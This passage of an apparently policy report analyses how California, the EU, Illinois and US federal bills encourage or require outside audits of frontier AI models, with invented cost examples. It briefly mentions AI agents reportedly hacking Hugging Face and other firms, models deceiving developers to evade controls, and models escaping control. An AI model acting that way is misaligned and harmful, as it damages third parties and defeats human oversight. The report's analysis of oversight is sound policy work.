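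The credit for customers relies more on external evaluation, because somebody has to certify the products that qualify. Arbel suggests a credit of, say, 10% on the use of certified AI systems. A business that spent $200,000 a year on a certified model would save $20,000, and the developer of an uncertified model would have to cut its price by about 10% to match. The reward would grow with a developer's sales, reaching $100 million on $1 billion of eligible sales, though taxpayers would bear the cost. The credit could also influence foreign developers, as American credits for energy-efficient products led manufacturers abroad to redesign their appliances and cars.

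Arbel accepts that governments would struggle to distinguish safety research from work that simply makes models more capable, and he and a co-author have designed audits to deal with this. He also argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no sense. But a company could simply claim the credit for safety research it had already planned, and the government would pay for nothing new. Most of the actions that food companies reported under the Responsibility Deal seem to have been planned already.

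Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake. He points to a workplace safety programme whose members get a flag to fly and have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. Safer workplaces may be more likely to join, so the figure does not show how much difference the flag makes.

### When an audit pays for itself

Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, now operates in a place where audits are voluntary. Suppose that:

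- an audit costs $3 million, including staff time and computing power;
- Larkspur has a 2% chance over the next year of an accident that leads to a $500 million lawsuit;
- without an audit, it has a 50% chance of losing that lawsuit.

The cost of an audit under SB 813 is a guess because nobody has sold one yet. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That was an accident investigation, and the sum excludes salaries, but it suggests that computing power alone can be a noticeable share of an audit's cost.

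Larkspur's expected loss in court is 2% × $500 million × 50%, or $5 million. If an audit lowers the 50% chance of losing by 10 percentage points, the expected loss falls by $1 million, so a $3 million audit pays for itself only if it lowers that chance by at least 30 points. The table applies this calculation to the three versions of SB 813, using invented figures for how much each would lower Larkspur's chance of losing.

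| Legal benefit | Chance of losing after an audit | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | 5% | $4.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 15% | $3.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Relevant evidence | 45% | $0.5 million | −$2.5 million |

Under the enacted clause, Larkspur would break even only if its legal risk were much higher, such as a 12% chance of the same lawsuit or a 2% chance of one for $3 billion. The riskiest developers therefore gain the most from an audit.

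The audit becomes less attractive if it delays a release. If each day of delay cost Larkspur $1 million, a four-week delay would cost $28 million. Even complete immunity would save only $5 million, so no legal benefit could make up for the delay. Legal protection is thus least effective at encouraging evaluations before release, which is often when the public would gain most from them.

The audit might also find a fault that Larkspur cannot fix. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and that it would raise Larkspur's chance of losing in court to 95%. Under the enacted clause, Larkspur's average chance of losing would be 90% × 45% plus 10% × 95%, which is 50%, the same as without an audit. A developer that suspects a problem would have a reason to avoid an audit.

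Larkspur might still pay for an audit to reassure customers or investors. Mondaq's analysis advises investors to ask whether a company has had one. But as with the cash payments for vaccination, a small reward is more likely to persuade an undecided company than one with a strong reason to refuse.

### When a reward makes the public worse off

The main objection to a larger reward is that developers could earn it with a shallow audit. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take precautions that no rule requires. If a shallow audit removes most of that threat, developers may stop taking those precautions.

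Suppose Larkspur could spend $2 million on better monitoring, which would halve its chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. With no audit, the monitoring would save it an expected $2.5 million in court (1% × $500 million × 50%), so it would buy the monitoring. With an affirmative defence, the same monitoring would save only $250,000, and with a rebuttable presumption $750,000, so in either case Larkspur would buy the audit and skip the monitoring. Under the enacted clause, the monitoring would save $2.25 million, so Larkspur would still buy it, but not the audit.

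On these figures, any legal benefit large enough to persuade Larkspur to buy the audit would also discourage it from adding the monitoring. If auditors required the monitoring for certification, the public would be safer than before. If they only checked that Larkspur had followed its own procedures, the chance of an accident would stay at 2% instead of falling to 1%, and injured people would be less likely to receive compensation. California avoided this danger by making the reward small, which leaves developers with little reason to seek an audit.

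Lawmakers could instead keep a large reward and try to make audits more thorough. SB 813 bans fees that depend on an audit's results, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor may still be lenient to win the next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

The power to remove a bad IVO helps only if officials can recognize shallow work. IVOs don't have to send their findings to the agency, so it might discover a careless audit only after an accident. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct by auditors and protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle, which may reveal some problems sooner.

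California's experts suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but an assigned auditor could still do a shallow audit if the standard allowed it. The experts' proposal for state baseline standards is therefore a better answer to this objection. A legislature could also reserve strong legal protection for audits in which the auditor tests the model with its safeguards off and confirms that the developer has fixed any problems found. Such audits would cost more and take longer, so fewer developers would volunteer for them.

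### Insurance, optional and required

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. If an insurer relies on a shallow evaluation and charges a developer too little, it loses its own money when claims arrive.

An insurer might expect to pay out $5 million a year on Larkspur's behalf and charge Larkspur a $6 million premium. If an outside evaluation showed that better monitoring had halved the chance of an accident, the insurer could halve the premium to $3 million. The $3 million saved would cover the $2 million of monitoring and leave $1 million for the evaluation. That is not enough for the $3 million audit, so a discount like this would probably support only a cheaper one, unless the insurer demanded a more thorough audit.

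If insurance is optional, a developer that dislikes the price or the evaluation can go uninsured. A large company may be able to pay most claims itself, and a risky one has the strongest reason to do so because its premium is the highest. The premium discount then works like any other voluntary reward, and the developers that most need an evaluation may avoid it.

If the law instead requires developers to carry insurance, a developer must satisfy at least one insurer before it can lawfully operate. If every insurer demands an outside evaluation, the developer must undergo one even though no law mentions evaluation. A developer that no insurer will cover has to stop operating. This would give insurers something close to the power to license AI developers, and they would use it to limit their own losses, which differ from the public's.

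The gap between an insurer's loss and the total damage is largest in a catastrophe. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between these accidents, although the larger ones are the main reason for evaluating frontier models. Raising the limit would help, but insurers might not offer enough cover for a kind of accident with almost no history of claims.

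Insurance also depends on developers being liable. If SB 813 had kept its affirmative defence, a certificate would have defeated most claims, and insurers would have risked little from a careless evaluation. The enacted law barely changes liability, so California could still require developers to buy insurance.

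## Disclosure and default duties in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

California's audit incentives let developers refuse an audit, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to tell the public how far outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Digital Policy Alert lists SB 53 as in force since 1 January 2026. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must go further and use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The European Commission also has the power to test a model itself.

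### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

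A large developer must publish two documents that deal with outside evaluation:

- a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which describes, among other things, how the company approaches using third parties to assess the risks and its safeguards;
- a transparency report, due by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, which summarises its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

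Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as releasing it, so a company can arrange tests before it publishes anything.

A company that used no outside evaluators can comply with SB 53's disclosure rule by saying so. It does not have to give a reason, and it faces no penalty for the lack of outside testing. If it falsely claims that outsiders tested the model, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the company made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

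SB 53 does not define a third-party evaluator or specify what the summary must cover. A company could probably describe two days of testing by a paid contractor and a month of testing by a government institute in much the same words, without stating who chose the evaluator or how much access it had.

SB 53 does more to enforce developers' own commitments than to require tests. A large developer must follow its own framework, and violating it carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement. If the hypothetical developer Larkspur released a model that no outsider had tested, the legal result would depend on what Larkspur had written about outside testing.

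| Sentence in Larkspur's framework | Result of releasing without an outside test |
|---|---|
| "Outside evaluators test every frontier model before release" | Larkspur has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million |
| "We seek outside testing where appropriate" | The attorney general would struggle to prove a breach |
| "We do not use third parties to assess catastrophic risk" | Larkspur has complied, as long as its report admits that it used none |

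Because Larkspur writes the sentence itself, it has a reason to make it vague. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that had promised outside testing before 2026 therefore gained reasons both to keep that promise and to soften it.

### How lawmakers removed the duty to test

July 2025 amendments to SB 53, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed it before the bill reached the governor.

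New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that the first version required outside evaluation and that lawmakers dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. Like SB 53, the final act only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and it covers the same companies. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but its act does not protect whistleblowers.

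Supporters of disclosure think it is the right place to begin. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that mandatory transparency can still hold developers to their safety commitments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the opposite view, warning that without third-party verification the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The law's text partly supports this warning, since only the attorney general can sue for the penalty and SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model or inspect a developer's records.

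### The first year of SB 53

California will begin publishing official evidence on SB 53 in 2027. By 1 January that year, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the safety incidents developers have reported, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. None of these documents has to include the number of models that outsiders tested.

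The number of companies SB 53 covers is uncertain. According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated as of May 2026 that only three models had passed 10^26 calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Outsiders' estimates can miss models, so the law may cover more developers. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it.

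The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November and led by Scott Singer. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between legislating early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government checks their claims and learns enough to write better laws. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but adds that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

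SB 53 aims to verify developers' safety claims, but it still relies mostly on trust. Developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks of using their models internally, but these are confidential, and the office has to rely on what the companies write. Newsom acknowledged this gap in September when he proposed outside checks on companies' safety documents.

The incident rules also have a gap. Most reportable events involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did less damage than that, the developer would have to report it only when the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The attorney general might therefore learn about a serious testing failure from the news rather than from the developer.

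A dispute over whether a developer followed its framework would probably depend on wording like Larkspur's, and the best evidence would be inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who manage safety risks if they report a violation, and their reports may be the most realistic way for a breach to become known. The law does not protect outside evaluators, who may know just as much but are bound by their contracts with the developer.

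### Outside evaluation by default in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. According to a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

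Before a signatory puts such a model on the European market, it must test the model internally and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, sound information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give them adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

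The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This definition is stricter than anything in SB 53. It could cast doubt on whether Accenture qualifies as an independent evaluator of Anthropic, although a single fee does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent.

A company can skip the outside evaluation in two situations.

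The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The new model then has to pass three checks:

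1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

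Suppose Larkspur has already assessed a model that scores 70 on a general benchmark and 60 on a hacking benchmark. A cheaper model that scores 62 and 51 could be exempt from outside evaluation. A new flagship that scores 80 and 60 would normally need outside evaluators even for hacking, because its general score is higher. The exception seems well suited to small updates and cheaper versions. Its weakness is that Larkspur runs the benchmarks and makes the judgement itself. An older reference model may also never have had an outside evaluation, so the comparison could rest entirely on developers' own work.

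The second exception is for a company that fails to find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint anyone, it may proceed without an external evaluation, but it must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

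This exception is necessary because few organisations can do the work, and under a strict duty, a shortage of evaluators could block every release. It is also easier to abuse, since a company could offer terms that good evaluators turn down and then report that it found nobody. The company must give evaluators adequate access and time, which limits this tactic, but somebody has to check what it offered. The clause does not require the company to get approval before release from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

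Like the American executive order of June, the default applies late in a model's development. Signatories must run lighter checks throughout training, but these need not involve outsiders.

### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary and a signatory can withdraw at any time, but the AI Act applies either way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and that the Commission will then focus on checking that it does. A company that does not follow the Code has to show compliance in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and access to its models. The main benefits of signing are therefore a clearer standard and probably fewer requests.

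It is disputed whether companies that haven't signed the Code must use outside evaluators. CSIS reads the AI Act as requiring companies to evaluate their models but letting them choose between internal and external evaluators, and industry objected during the drafting that the Code's clause went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Commission now appears to take a broader view of the Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act itself obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts. If she is right, the default applies to those companies whether or not they sign, so signing matters much less.

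Meta has the most at stake in this disagreement. It declined to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

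### The power to test a model directly

The Commission can also evaluate a model without relying on the developer's choice of evaluator. Companies have had to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out a sequence:

1. The Commission sends the company a formal request for documents and information, with a deadline and a warning about fines.
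2. Before asking for access to the model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can open an evaluation under Article 92 after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also open one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.
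4. The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel.
5. It can demand access through the company's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
6. Depending on the findings, it can require the company to comply or reduce the risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

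Article 92 does not mention model weights. The Commission could argue that inspecting a model's internal states is an appropriate technical means, but a company could contest this. The outcome would determine whether official evaluators get white-box access or something closer to black-box access. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can use its powers both before and after a model's release.

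Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for breaching the Act's duties, giving a misleading answer, refusing access, or failing to take measures the Commission requires. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

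The threat of a fine makes access to the model a mandate, while the power to have a model withdrawn comes close to compulsion.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to grant it access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. UK AISI, which has no legal power over developers, had already tested Mythos directly. Technical skill and a good relationship with the company can evidently secure access when a law that is not yet fully in force does not.

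The AI Office used its new powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent one set of requests about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

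The Commission is also preparing to do its own testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Staffing may limit its testing more than legal authority does. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and urged the Commission to copy UK AISI's higher pay and faster hiring.

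Press reports differ on how far enforcement has gone. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. One likely issue is that some of these agents were still being tested, while the Act's main duties apply to models on the market. On 6 November, however, the Commission was still sending the two companies new questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first round and officials were analysing the replies. She said that requests for information always come first and that an investigation may follow, which suggests that the AI Office had not yet opened a formal investigation or evaluated a model under Article 92.

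Virkkunen's account also shows the limits of self-reporting. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Officials who rely on a company's reports cannot learn what the company has missed. This is the best argument for the Commission having its own test environments.

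### More testing, or more reporting?

SB 53 probably increases reporting more than external testing. A company that relied entirely on its own staff for evaluations in 2025 could do the same in 2026, as long as it disclosed this. Disclosure might still lead to more external testing if customers, journalists or judges penalised companies that reported none, or if lawmakers used the reports to justify a stricter rule. Britain's early salt-reduction programme drew on both kinds of pressure, but it also had specific targets and an independent measure of how much salt people ate. California has no such targets for external evaluation and no independent measure of it.

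The European default should have a stronger effect, because a signatory that does no outside testing needs a reason that fits one of the exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic, both prominent signatories, already let outsiders test their models before the Code existed, so for them the Code may do more to improve evaluators' access and time than to add new evaluations. The largest increase in outside testing would come from companies that have done little of it, provided they sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the Code's requirements, and four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

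Outside testing grew during 2026, but the timing suggests causes other than SB 53. CSIS reports that CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as Washington's concern about Mythos grew in the spring. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators after the Hugging Face attack. Neither development came soon after SB 53 took effect in January. The Commission's questions in August may have added to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

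A fairer test would compare the same eight developers over several years, separating those that signed the Code from those that did not. That comparison would still be imperfect, because companies that already favour outside testing are more likely to sign. It would also need details that SB 53 does not require companies to publish, such as who tested each model, for how long and with what access. The Commission can demand those details from companies in Europe, and could publish how often signatories rely on each exception without revealing trade secrets.

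## Compulsory independent audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act

Lawmakers in California and New York dropped outside audits from their frontier AI bills before passing them, but Illinois lawmakers kept them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Two federal proposals would go further. They would have outsiders judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough, and they would give the government a way to halt a model.

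### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same companies as California's SB 53, those that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2027, they must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to do so.

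The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. In practice, this means answering questions like these:

- Does the framework cover all ten required topics, such as risk thresholds, the use of third parties and the protection of unreleased model weights?
- Has the company followed it?
- Did the company publish a transparency report with each new frontier model?
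- Has it sent the state regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally?

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but this duty is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check it. A company could hide an incident from the state and still get a clean audit, unless hiding it also violated the company's framework.

The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention access to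 models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that a model counts as material the auditor reasonably needs.

In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how much power the company's senior safety staff have. The auditor must also describe its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The redaction rules are much like those in SB 53. State officials have a right to see the report, but apparently only with similar redactions. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

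A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. If an audit costs $3 million, as in the earlier example of the invented developer Larkspur, refusing the first one could save $2 million, though the attorney general might treat the missing report as a second violation. The refusal would also be public, and customers might take it into account. Illinois therefore requires the audit but sets a small penalty for refusing it, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release.

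### Following a plan and being safe

Suppose Larkspur's framework says it will add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 80 on its hacking test. A new model scores 78, and Larkspur releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor confirms that Larkspur ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its rule. Larkspur passes the audit even if a model that scores 60 could already shut down a hospital network.

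Illinois requires a developer to describe how it sets its thresholds but does not require the thresholds to be sensible. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act calls only for recommendations on compliance. The review of internal controls goes somewhat deeper, because it could reveal that a safety team lacks the authority to delay a launch, but the auditor is still assessing the company's ability to carry out its plan.

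A compliance audit is still worth having. In Illinois, unlike in California, an outsider will read a company's internal evidence of compliance every year. If Larkspur promised outside tests of every frontier model and skipped one, the auditor should find out. However, regular checks give Larkspur another reason to promise less.

### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It provides for a compliance audit like Illinois's and a separate judgement of risk.

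The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes tiers based on a developer's finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must undergo an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, which has to meet federal minimum requirements. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, must also hire a licensed IVO to assess it continuously. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending would need only the compliance audit, because it falls short of the higher spending threshold.

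The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Illinois does not require such a judgement about the danger itself. The Act's standard is permissive if an IVO applies it as simple arithmetic. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Few people would accept a chemical plant with those odds, but the model would pass because its expected damage is only $10 billion.

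Anthropic has written its own bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early, private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework the company published in June. Anthropic has an interest in the terms because the law would bind it and its competitors.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
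|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold | Minimum revenue and minimum AI spending, in tiers | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research (June framework) |
| Outside reviewer | An auditor for large developers, plus a licensed IVO for very large ones | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
| What the reviewer examines | Compliance with the framework; for very large developers, also whether risk is acceptable | The developer and its models, regularly |
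| Urgent warning | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours of finding an "imminent enumerated risk" |
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

The FRONTIER Act's audits would not apply to a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on frontier models but sold nothing, because it would not have $50 million in revenue. The spending test in Anthropic's framework would cover it. This difference matters because a model can be dangerous even while its developer is only using it internally. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the law could fail to cover dangerous models as they became cheaper to train.

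The proposals differ most on how to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

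Anthropic's proposal would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval before suspending a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect developers from a secretary who acted for political reasons, but the model could keep running while the department prepared its case. The FRONTIER Act's order could take effect sooner, but a company could lose weeks of business because of a mistaken finding.

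The FRONTIER Act's trigger also needs better drafting. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, these definitions make any material risk that exists today imminent. An IVO that concluded a model's benefits outweighed its risk could still have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Courts might read "imminent" in its ordinary sense, but an IVO would have to decide before any court had ruled.

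Both federal texts would make refusing review expensive or close to impossible. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so after three days Larkspur could owe as much as its audit would cost. The halting powers would compel developers to accept review.

### Support, opposition and prospects

Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect the public while giving developers clear rules. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Republican, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Fathom, which also sponsored California's SB 813, likes that the bill sets one public standard and licenses competing verifiers to find the best ways of testing against it. Fathom thinks a fixed method would soon be out of date.

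CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. This was two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and six days after California enacted its two laws on AI auditors. A company that expects regulation may prefer one federal audit to several separate state audits.

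The bill's main opponents object to its treatment of state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before any company has been audited. Conservatives who defend states' powers also dislike this approach. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, a "non-starter". He was referring to the bill's predecessor, a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years.

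On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which the federal rules would set a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does but would lose weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

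It may be hard to decide which law protects people more. Illinois covers a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends only $200 million a year on AI, while the FRONTIER Act would exempt it from audits. But the federal penalties are far higher, and the largest companies would be audited by an IVO. Illinois could keep its wider coverage if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but it might lose its entire law if they compared them as a whole. Illinois has already reduced the chance of duplicate audits by letting its emergency agency designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit and incident-reporting rules, which a developer can then follow instead.

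The technology industry wants uniform AI rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. A federal floor would give companies less uniformity than they want, because any state could still add requirements.

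The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November. Trahan's revised version had no published text at the end of that month. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

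Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. President Trump could still veto what they pass. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy campaigner doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, while CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, expected some federal movement. States may add audit rules sooner. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider in early 2027 whether to license IVOs.

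### When the audited company chooses and pays

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act also requires each developer to "retain" its auditor, and very large developers to retain an IVO as well. AI Frontiers considers this arrangement a basic flaw in proposals for IVOs. As in California, auditors whose fees cannot depend on the result still want the developer to hire them again the next year.

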